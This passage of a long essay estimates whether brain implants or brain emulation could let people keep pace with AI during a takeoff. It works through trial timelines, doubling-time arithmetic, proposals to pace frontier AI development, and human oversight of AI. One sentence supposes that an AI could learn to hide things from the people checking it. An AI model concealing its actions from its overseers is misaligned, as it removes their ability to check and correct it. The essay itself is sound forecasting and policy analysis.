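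Amodei suggests that better cell and animal models, or even computer simulations, could reduce how many trials researchers have to repeat in people. An AI with an accurate model of brain tissue could reject a bad electrode before anyone implanted it. But to predict harm in the fifth year, the model would need evidence from people who have had implants for at least five years, and only a few dozen such people exist. The model would be more reliable for a small change to a familiar electrode than for a new way of writing to the brain, where Sabes says doctors can't yet predict even the immediate effects.

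Regulators could also move faster. They approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei says two months would arguably have been enough. He argues that many drug trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect any benefit. An implant that made people much better at their jobs would need only a small trial to show the benefit.

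Proving an implant safe would still take many people. If none of 30 volunteers has a serious bleed in the first year, the true risk could still be as high as about 10%. If none of 3,000 volunteers has one, the risk is unlikely to be above 0.1%. AI and robots could help most with safety by automating the surgery, which could make a trial of that size possible within months.

Governments could also let informed volunteers have implants before the long trials end. In the optimistic case, the first volunteer could have a new device ten months after design begins, compared with 34 months today. If takeoff lasts only a few years, early access may be the only way for anyone to receive several generations of implants before it ends. But early access wouldn't make late harm appear any sooner. If a fault took three years to develop, thousands of people might already have the implant when the first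 person noticed it.

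## Calculating how long a takeoff would have to last

Implants can help people keep up only if they become available before the takeoff ends and the people who have them then improve fast enough to stay useful. A longer takeoff allows more time for implants to become available, but it does less to help people who already have them, because AI keeps improving too.

### When the implants would arrive

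Implants arrive in time if

T > n × g + R

T is the length of the takeoff, n is the number of device generations still missing when it begins, and g is the time each generation takes with AI's help. R is the time needed to manufacture the last device, implant it in enough people and teach them to use it.

The value of n depends on what the last device has to do. If the target is a million neurons, the number of electrodes would have to grow about a thousandfold from Neuralink's 1,024. Neuralink's implant has roughly ten times as many electrodes as BrainGate's first one, and three more tenfold increases would be enough. If each generation only doubled the number, it would take ten generations. Neither figure includes the work of writing thoughts into the brain, and nobody can say how many attempts that would take.

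How long the roll-out takes depends on how many people the test requires to have implants. A government that wanted 200 people to oversee AI could give them all implants within a few months. Fifty surgical robots, each doing one operation per working day, could give implants to about 12,500 people a year. At that rate, reaching 100 million workers would take 8,000 years, and even with a thousand times as many robots it would take eight. The cases below allow two or three years for the roll-out, enough for 50 robots to give implants to tens of thousands of people.

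Work done before takeoff reduces n, but a year of it achieves less than a year of work during takeoff. Suppose three generations are missing, takeoff is five years away, and each generation takes seven years at today's pace but would take four with AI's help during takeoff. Five years of work at today's pace finishes five sevenths of a generation, which would have taken only 2.9 years during takeoff. Subtracting 2.9 from the twelve years needed for three generations means the takeoff would have to last about nine years. Subtracting the full five years, which gives seven, would be right only if implant work already went as fast as it will during takeoff.

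There may be little time before takeoff begins. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI runs the whole research loop, less than a year away. The cases below assume that human augmentation gets no head start.

### Three cases

| Case | Generations missing | Years per generation | Roll-out | Takeoff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
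| Fast | 3 | 1 | 2 years | 5 years |
| Middle | 3 | 2.5 | 2 years | 9.5 years |
| Slow | 3 | 5.5 | 3 years | 19.5 years |

The fast case uses one year, the time Amodei thinks a new drug might take from start to finish. That is shorter than any estimate for implants. The middle case uses the optimistic total for one generation of implants developed with AI's help, and the slow case uses the cautious total.

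The next table compares these with takeoff lengths from growth models and from the pace METR measured at Anthropic. Each takeoff covers progress that would have taken six years at the earlier rate, and the last three columns show by how many years implants would miss it.

| Takeoff estimate | Length | Fast case | Middle case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, software 32 times as fast | 4.5 months | 4.6 | 9.1 | 19.1 |
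| Model, software 8 times as fast | 1.5 years | 3.5 | 8 | 18 |
| Model, software 2 times as fast | 6 years | In time | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| Measured pace, high value | 2 years | 3 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Measured pace, middle value | 3 years | 2 | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| Measured pace, low value | 4.6 years | 0.4 | 4.9 | 14.9 |
| Measured pace, low value, fixed chips | 7.5 years | In time | 2 | 12 |

Implants arrive in time only in the fast case, and only if AI progress is near the slow end of the estimates. The measured rows also assume that the pace of AI progress stays constant, which favors implants. Davidson's 2023 talk, *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, gave a tenfold increase in software progress as an example of what might follow once AI could do all AI research. With chips fixed, six years of progress would then take 14 months, and implants would be almost four years late even in the fast case.

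Volunteers could get implants sooner than the public. In the optimistic timetable, a company that begins each new design at the end of the previous small trial completes a cycle every 16 months, and the first volunteer receives a device ten months after its design begins. Someone could therefore have a third-generation implant after two cycles and ten months, or 42 months in total. That would be too late for a three-year takeoff but in time for one lasting 4.6 years. At most a few dozen people would receive the implant, with no long-term evidence about either of its predecessors. This might be worth doing if a small group of overseers could change the outcome, but it can't help a workforce.

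### Why the gap keeps growing

Suppose AI's ability doubles every 6 months and merged humans' ability every 24. In 24 months AI doubles four times and merged humans once, so the ratio between them doubles three times, or once every 8 months. In general,

1/G = 1/A − 1/M

where A is the doubling time for AI, M is the doubling time for merged humans and G is the doubling time for the gap. If the two start level, AI is 8 times as able after two years and 64 times after four. Faster progress on implants would help surprisingly little. If merged humans doubled every 12 months instead of every 24, the gap would still double every year, and it would stop growing only if they doubled as fast as AI.

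A merged human would improve along with AI at first, because part of her is AI, but a supporter of merging can object that she should improve whenever AI does. The table compares the speed of the engineer from the earlier example, who has to do 5% of a project herself while AI does the rest, with that of an AI that does the whole project alone. It assumes that AI starts at human speed and doubles in speed every six months.

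| Years since the start | AI alone | Merged engineer | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 1.15 times |
| 2 | 16 | 9.1 | 1.75 times |
| 3 | 64 | 15.4 | 4.2 times |
| 4 | 256 | 18.6 | 14 times |
| 5 | 1,024 | 19.6 | 52 times |

After two years she works nine times as fast as before and more than half as fast as AI alone. Anyone judging implants then would probably call them a success. Three years later she is close to her maximum speed of 20, and AI is 52 times as fast as she is.

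If s is AI's speed and f is the share of the work that must go through the brain, AI's lead is 1 + f(s − 1). Better implants might lower f. But to stay within a factor of two of AI after five years, the engineer would need an f below 0.1%, or about six minutes of a 100-hour project, and each further doubling of AI's speed would halve that time. She can keep up only by leaving nearly all of the thinking to the AI, which would then be doing the job for her.

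A slower takeoff would only delay AI's lead over augmented humans. If AI's speed doubled every year instead of every six months, AI would be 52 times as fast as an augmented human after ten years instead of five. If a person's own part of the work has a maximum speed, no takeoff is long enough for them to keep pace with AI indefinitely.

### How much time an implant would buy

The contribution and oversight tests are easier to pass, because neither requires people to match AI's speed. Ability at a job can be roughly represented as a single number, with a person assumed to stop contributing when AI's number passes hers. An implant that multiplies her ability by b then postpones that moment by log₂(b) × A, where A is AI's doubling time, because AI's ability has to double log₂(b) more times to catch up.

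| What the implant does to her ability | If AI doubles every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 10% | 25 days | 7 weeks | 3.3 months |
| Raises it by 25% | 2 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| Doubles it | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| Multiplies it by ten | 20 months | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |

A perfect connection would raise the engineer's maximum speed by 25%, from 20 to 25. If her ability rose by the same percentage, she would stay useful two months longer in the first column and eight months longer in the last.

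The implant also has to arrive before this extra time runs out. Imagine an eight-year takeoff in which AI doubles every year and people without implants stop contributing after four. In the fast case, implants arrive in year five. An implant that multiplied ability by ten would keep its users contributing until a little after year seven, giving them about two useful years. One that only doubled ability would keep them contributing until year five, so they would receive it too late to benefit.

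Real jobs vary more than this. Even without an implant, patients will still know more than AI about their own symptoms. In some jobs, AI may pass people at the most important skill years before it passes them overall.

People can oversee AI for longer than they can contribute to its work if checking is easier than doing. Suppose checking a plan takes a tenth of the ability needed to write it. An overseer could then keep up for 3.3 doublings after AI overtook her, or 20 months if AI's ability doubles every six months. An implant that doubled her ability would add six months. This estimate assumes that checking stays ten times easier, but checking probably gets harder if the AI learns to hide things.

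### The assumption that matters most

The next table starts from the middle case, which needs a takeoff of 9.5 years, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Takeoff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Generations missing | 1 to 10 | 4.5 to 27 years |
| Years per generation | 1 to 5.5 | 5 to 18.5 years |
| Roll-out | 6 months to 8 years | 8 to 15.5 years |

The number of implant generations still needed affects the answer most and has the least evidence behind it. If the next implant were already good enough, the takeoff would need to last only four and a half years, slightly less than the lowest estimate based on the measured pace. If reaching a million neurons took ten doublings, no estimate of AI progress would leave nearly enough time. Working out what an implant would have to do to be useful to a healthy person would therefore improve the forecast more than a better figure for the length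 of trials.

f matters more for parity than any of these inputs. Someone who expects implants to speed up thought itself, and to keep speeding it up, can reject the ceiling and reach a different conclusion, but they would need to explain how an implant could do that.

### What other people have concluded

On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares use the cyborg horse to argue that implants would arrive too late. The analogy doesn't give a number of years, but the estimates for implants support its conclusion, since more than a third of each implant generation goes to waiting for bodies to respond. Separately, they ask what good it would do a person to download experiences and control ten computers by thought if an AI could do the same ten thousand times faster with a million computers. If the AI's speed advantage doubled every eight months, it would take almost nine years to grow from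 parity to ten thousand times. But the argument doesn't need a gap that large, because merged humans could fall well behind in a much shorter takeoff.

The most specific estimate comes from a commenter on the forum post *We have to Upgrade*, who thinks the enhancements on offer could keep up with human-level AI for no more than "a few weeks or months". The commenter argues that AI research would rapidly improve AI while brains stayed much the same, so a human joined to an AI would soon be effectively an AI system. The comment includes no calculation, but the estimate is consistent with a modest enhancement. If AI ability doubles every six months, AI would match a 10% gain in human ability in 25 days and a 50% gain in three and a half months. Keeping up for much longer would require either much better implants or much slower AI progress.

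The same commenter doubts that implants can raise adult intelligence very far, because many of the differences between people arise while the brain is first developing. Any benefit would then have to come early, through better decisions about the first human-level AI. Implants might also allow a limited kind of mind-reading, which American and Chinese leaders could use to prove to each other that they were telling the truth about an AI treaty. People wouldn't have to keep pace with AI to get these benefits, but the devices don't exist yet.

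The post, which had appeared by April 2023, favours merging, but its estimate is gloomy. Its author expected upgrading humans to take about 15 years, with very large error bars. Human-level AI would arrive in three to four years, and people would lose control of it two to three years after that, or about six years in all. The author wrote the post because of this nine-year shortfall, hoping to get more people to work on brain interfaces. The AI half of the forecast has held up well, as three to four years from early 2023 means 2026 or 2027. Brain interfaces have progressed more slowly, and no implant has yet improved a healthy person's thinking.

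Some readers found even 15 years far too optimistic. One put the chance of an upgrade by then at essentially zero, arguing that ethical reviews and human trials alone would take about that long even if a method already worked in chimpanzees. Another had begun a doctorate in neuroscience to enhance human intelligence, but left after deciding it would take 50 to 75 years. This reader thought people needed about 20 years of delay, and that it was easier to gain a year of delay than to shorten the research by a year.

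Even a slow takeoff might leave only one to four years once AI can do open-ended research by itself. If such an AI thinks 20 to 100 times as fast as a person, it does at least 20 to 100 years of thinking in its first year. It could use that time to find better algorithms and then design faster chips, and end up thinking many thousands of times as fast as people without being any cleverer. This argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on superintelligence. Its weak point is that it assumes research speeds up as much as thinking does. AI researchers have to wait for experiments and chip factories, so Amdahl's law limits them too. Even so, one to four years is close to the estimate of two to five years based on the measured pace.

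Supporters still argue for enhancement. A May 2026 post that links to "We have to Upgrade" is titled *BCI Cognition Enhancement Can Reduce X-Risk*, where "X-risk" means existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Reducing that risk is a more modest goal than parity, since smarter people could do it without being as fast as AI. One commenter on "We have to Upgrade" argues that brain interfaces are easy to understand and could make money, so investors might pay for faster progress, and governments could promise in advance to buy devices that worked.

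*Biological superintelligence*, a post on another forum, makes the most ambitious proposal, which is to create superhuman minds modelled on the human brain, through implants, emulation or genetic engineering, before anyone builds human-level AI. That would avoid the problem of aligning AI. The author hopes that AI better than GPT-4 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2, but still below human level, could speed up the necessary science, and says that this depends partly on how slowly and smoothly AI approaches human level. AI has been in that range for several years. It has improved decoders, but there is no sign yet that it has shortened the time from one implant to the next. The minds' human origins would not guarantee good behaviour either, as Vinge pointed out in 1993.

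### Slowing AI down

People could also lengthen the takeoff on purpose, and by late 2026 leading figures at AI companies were asking for this. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that Pachocki hoped for a slowdown. OpenAI had just said that its AI agents did three days' work for each day's work by its human researchers.

That same month, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and their governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* followed in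 November and called for laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

Amodei wants to use the time to make AI safe, but implants would need much more time. With a three-year takeoff, two extra years would be just enough in the fast case. The middle case would need six and a half extra years and the slow case sixteen and a half. Anthropic's models now make as much progress in a year as they used to make in about two, so a three-year takeoff at today's pace would contain about six years of progress at the earlier rate. To spread that progress over the time implants need, companies would have to slow down to 60% of today's pace in the fast case, 32% in the middle case and 15% in the slow case. The last two are slower than AI progress was before the recent acceleration.

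How much time a political slowdown could gain depends on who takes part. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone, because China would catch up in about that time if American companies halted. China is only four to eight months behind, but catching up would take it longer than that because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. An international agreement could gain years, and possibly decades. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American lead is big enough for reasonable precautions, although he thinks Anthropic's own standards are woefully inadequate. With one extra year, implants would still arrive too late in every case unless takeoff already lasted four years or more. Only an international agreement could add enough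 time for the middle or slow case.

An agreement also needs something to measure, and Pachocki has proposed pretraining loss. Kaplan describes the proposal as a series of common limits, where each company promises not to cross the next limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. If the limits were 0.02 apart, a company would reach a new one about every seven weeks at the recent rate of 0.156 a year, calculated by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham. If it could cross only one limit every six months, loss would fall by 0.04 a year, about a quarter of the recent rate.

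That would be slow enough for the middle case if loss were the same thing as ability, but it isn't. As Lorica explains, Anthropic objects that companies held back in pretraining would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. They could also use the wait to find better training methods. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but wants any complete system of limits to make up for the drawbacks of loss.

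The design of a slowdown matters as much to implant makers as its length. A rule that kept the best AI from everyone would also take away the help that was supposed to shorten g. Some of the proposals from AI Futures would restrict only AI research. One would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier, but an implant maker could use the newest model immediately. If training takes three months, each round of AI self-improvement would then last at least a year. Six years of progress, made in four rounds worth 18 months each, would take at least four years instead of one. Another proposal would reserve perhaps 70% of a company's compute for outside customers, who could include implant makers.

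Slowing down during takeoff would also gain more implant progress than slowing down before it. An extra year before takeoff completes only a seventh of an implant generation at today's speed, while an extra year during takeoff, when AI could cut the generation time to two and a half years, would complete two fifths of one. AI Futures also prefers to slow down late, but its reasons are that more capable AI would be more useful for alignment research and that going too fast would be more dangerous by then.

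A long agreement might collapse before the implants arrived. If it had a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it would have an 81% chance of lasting the two years needed in the fast case, a 50% chance of lasting long enough in the middle case and an 18% chance in the slow one. A collapse could also leave someone in the middle of a ten-year implant programme with less time than if the agreement had never existed. AI Futures warns that companies could have large amounts of unused compute by then, and that the takeoff might be very fast once they were free to use it.

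Even a successful slowdown only postpones the loss of parity. If merged humans double their ability every 24 months, a speed limit that held AI to the same rate would stop the gap from growing until the limit ended. Contribution and oversight would benefit more than parity would, because people could use the extra years to decide what AI should do and to build tools for checking it.

### Brain emulation

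Brain emulation would mean scanning a particular person's brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. The copy would not be limited by the size of a skull, and researchers could try out a change on it and undo it the same afternoon, without surgery or healing. The roll-out would also be short, since a computer can duplicate a file in minutes. The commenter whose estimate for implants was a few weeks or months considers emulation far more powerful, because people could speed the copies up, multiply them and gradually enhance them.

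The first emulation is a long way off. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of a whole adult fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. Mapping a human brain within ten years would require the size of the largest mapped brain to double about every six months. A wiring map also leaves out much of what a working copy would need, such as how each connection changes with experience. A commenter on "Biological superintelligence" says the general view is that neither emulation nor good implants will come before human-level AI, and nothing since then gives a reason to disagree.

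AI could speed up emulation much more easily than implants, because scanning preserved brains doesn't require waiting for wounds to heal or monitoring patients for years. Most of the work is thinking or goes faster with more machines, and AI shortens both. Emulation might therefore arrive during a takeoff much too short for three generations of implants. But the AI would have to be very capable, so people would already be relying on it for the most important part of the work. They would need to have solved the oversight problem, at least for that AI, before any emulated people could help with it. The worry that AI developers would be the first to benefit from brain research also applies to emulation.

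An emulation might still fall behind AI after it was built. An unmodified copy has the same habits of thought as the original person, and it speeds up only when its hardware does. If chips doubled its speed every 24 months while better software and chips together doubled AI's ability every 6, the gap would double every 8 months, as it did for implants. To keep up, researchers would have to rewrite the copy's thinking as fast as they improved AI, and after enough changes it would be hard to say whether the original person was still there. Cost would also favor AI. If emulating a brain takes 20 petaflops, running one copy at 100 times human speed would take about 2,000 H100 chips. A company that could get the same work from an AI on 200 chips would choose the emulation only if it wanted a human mind.
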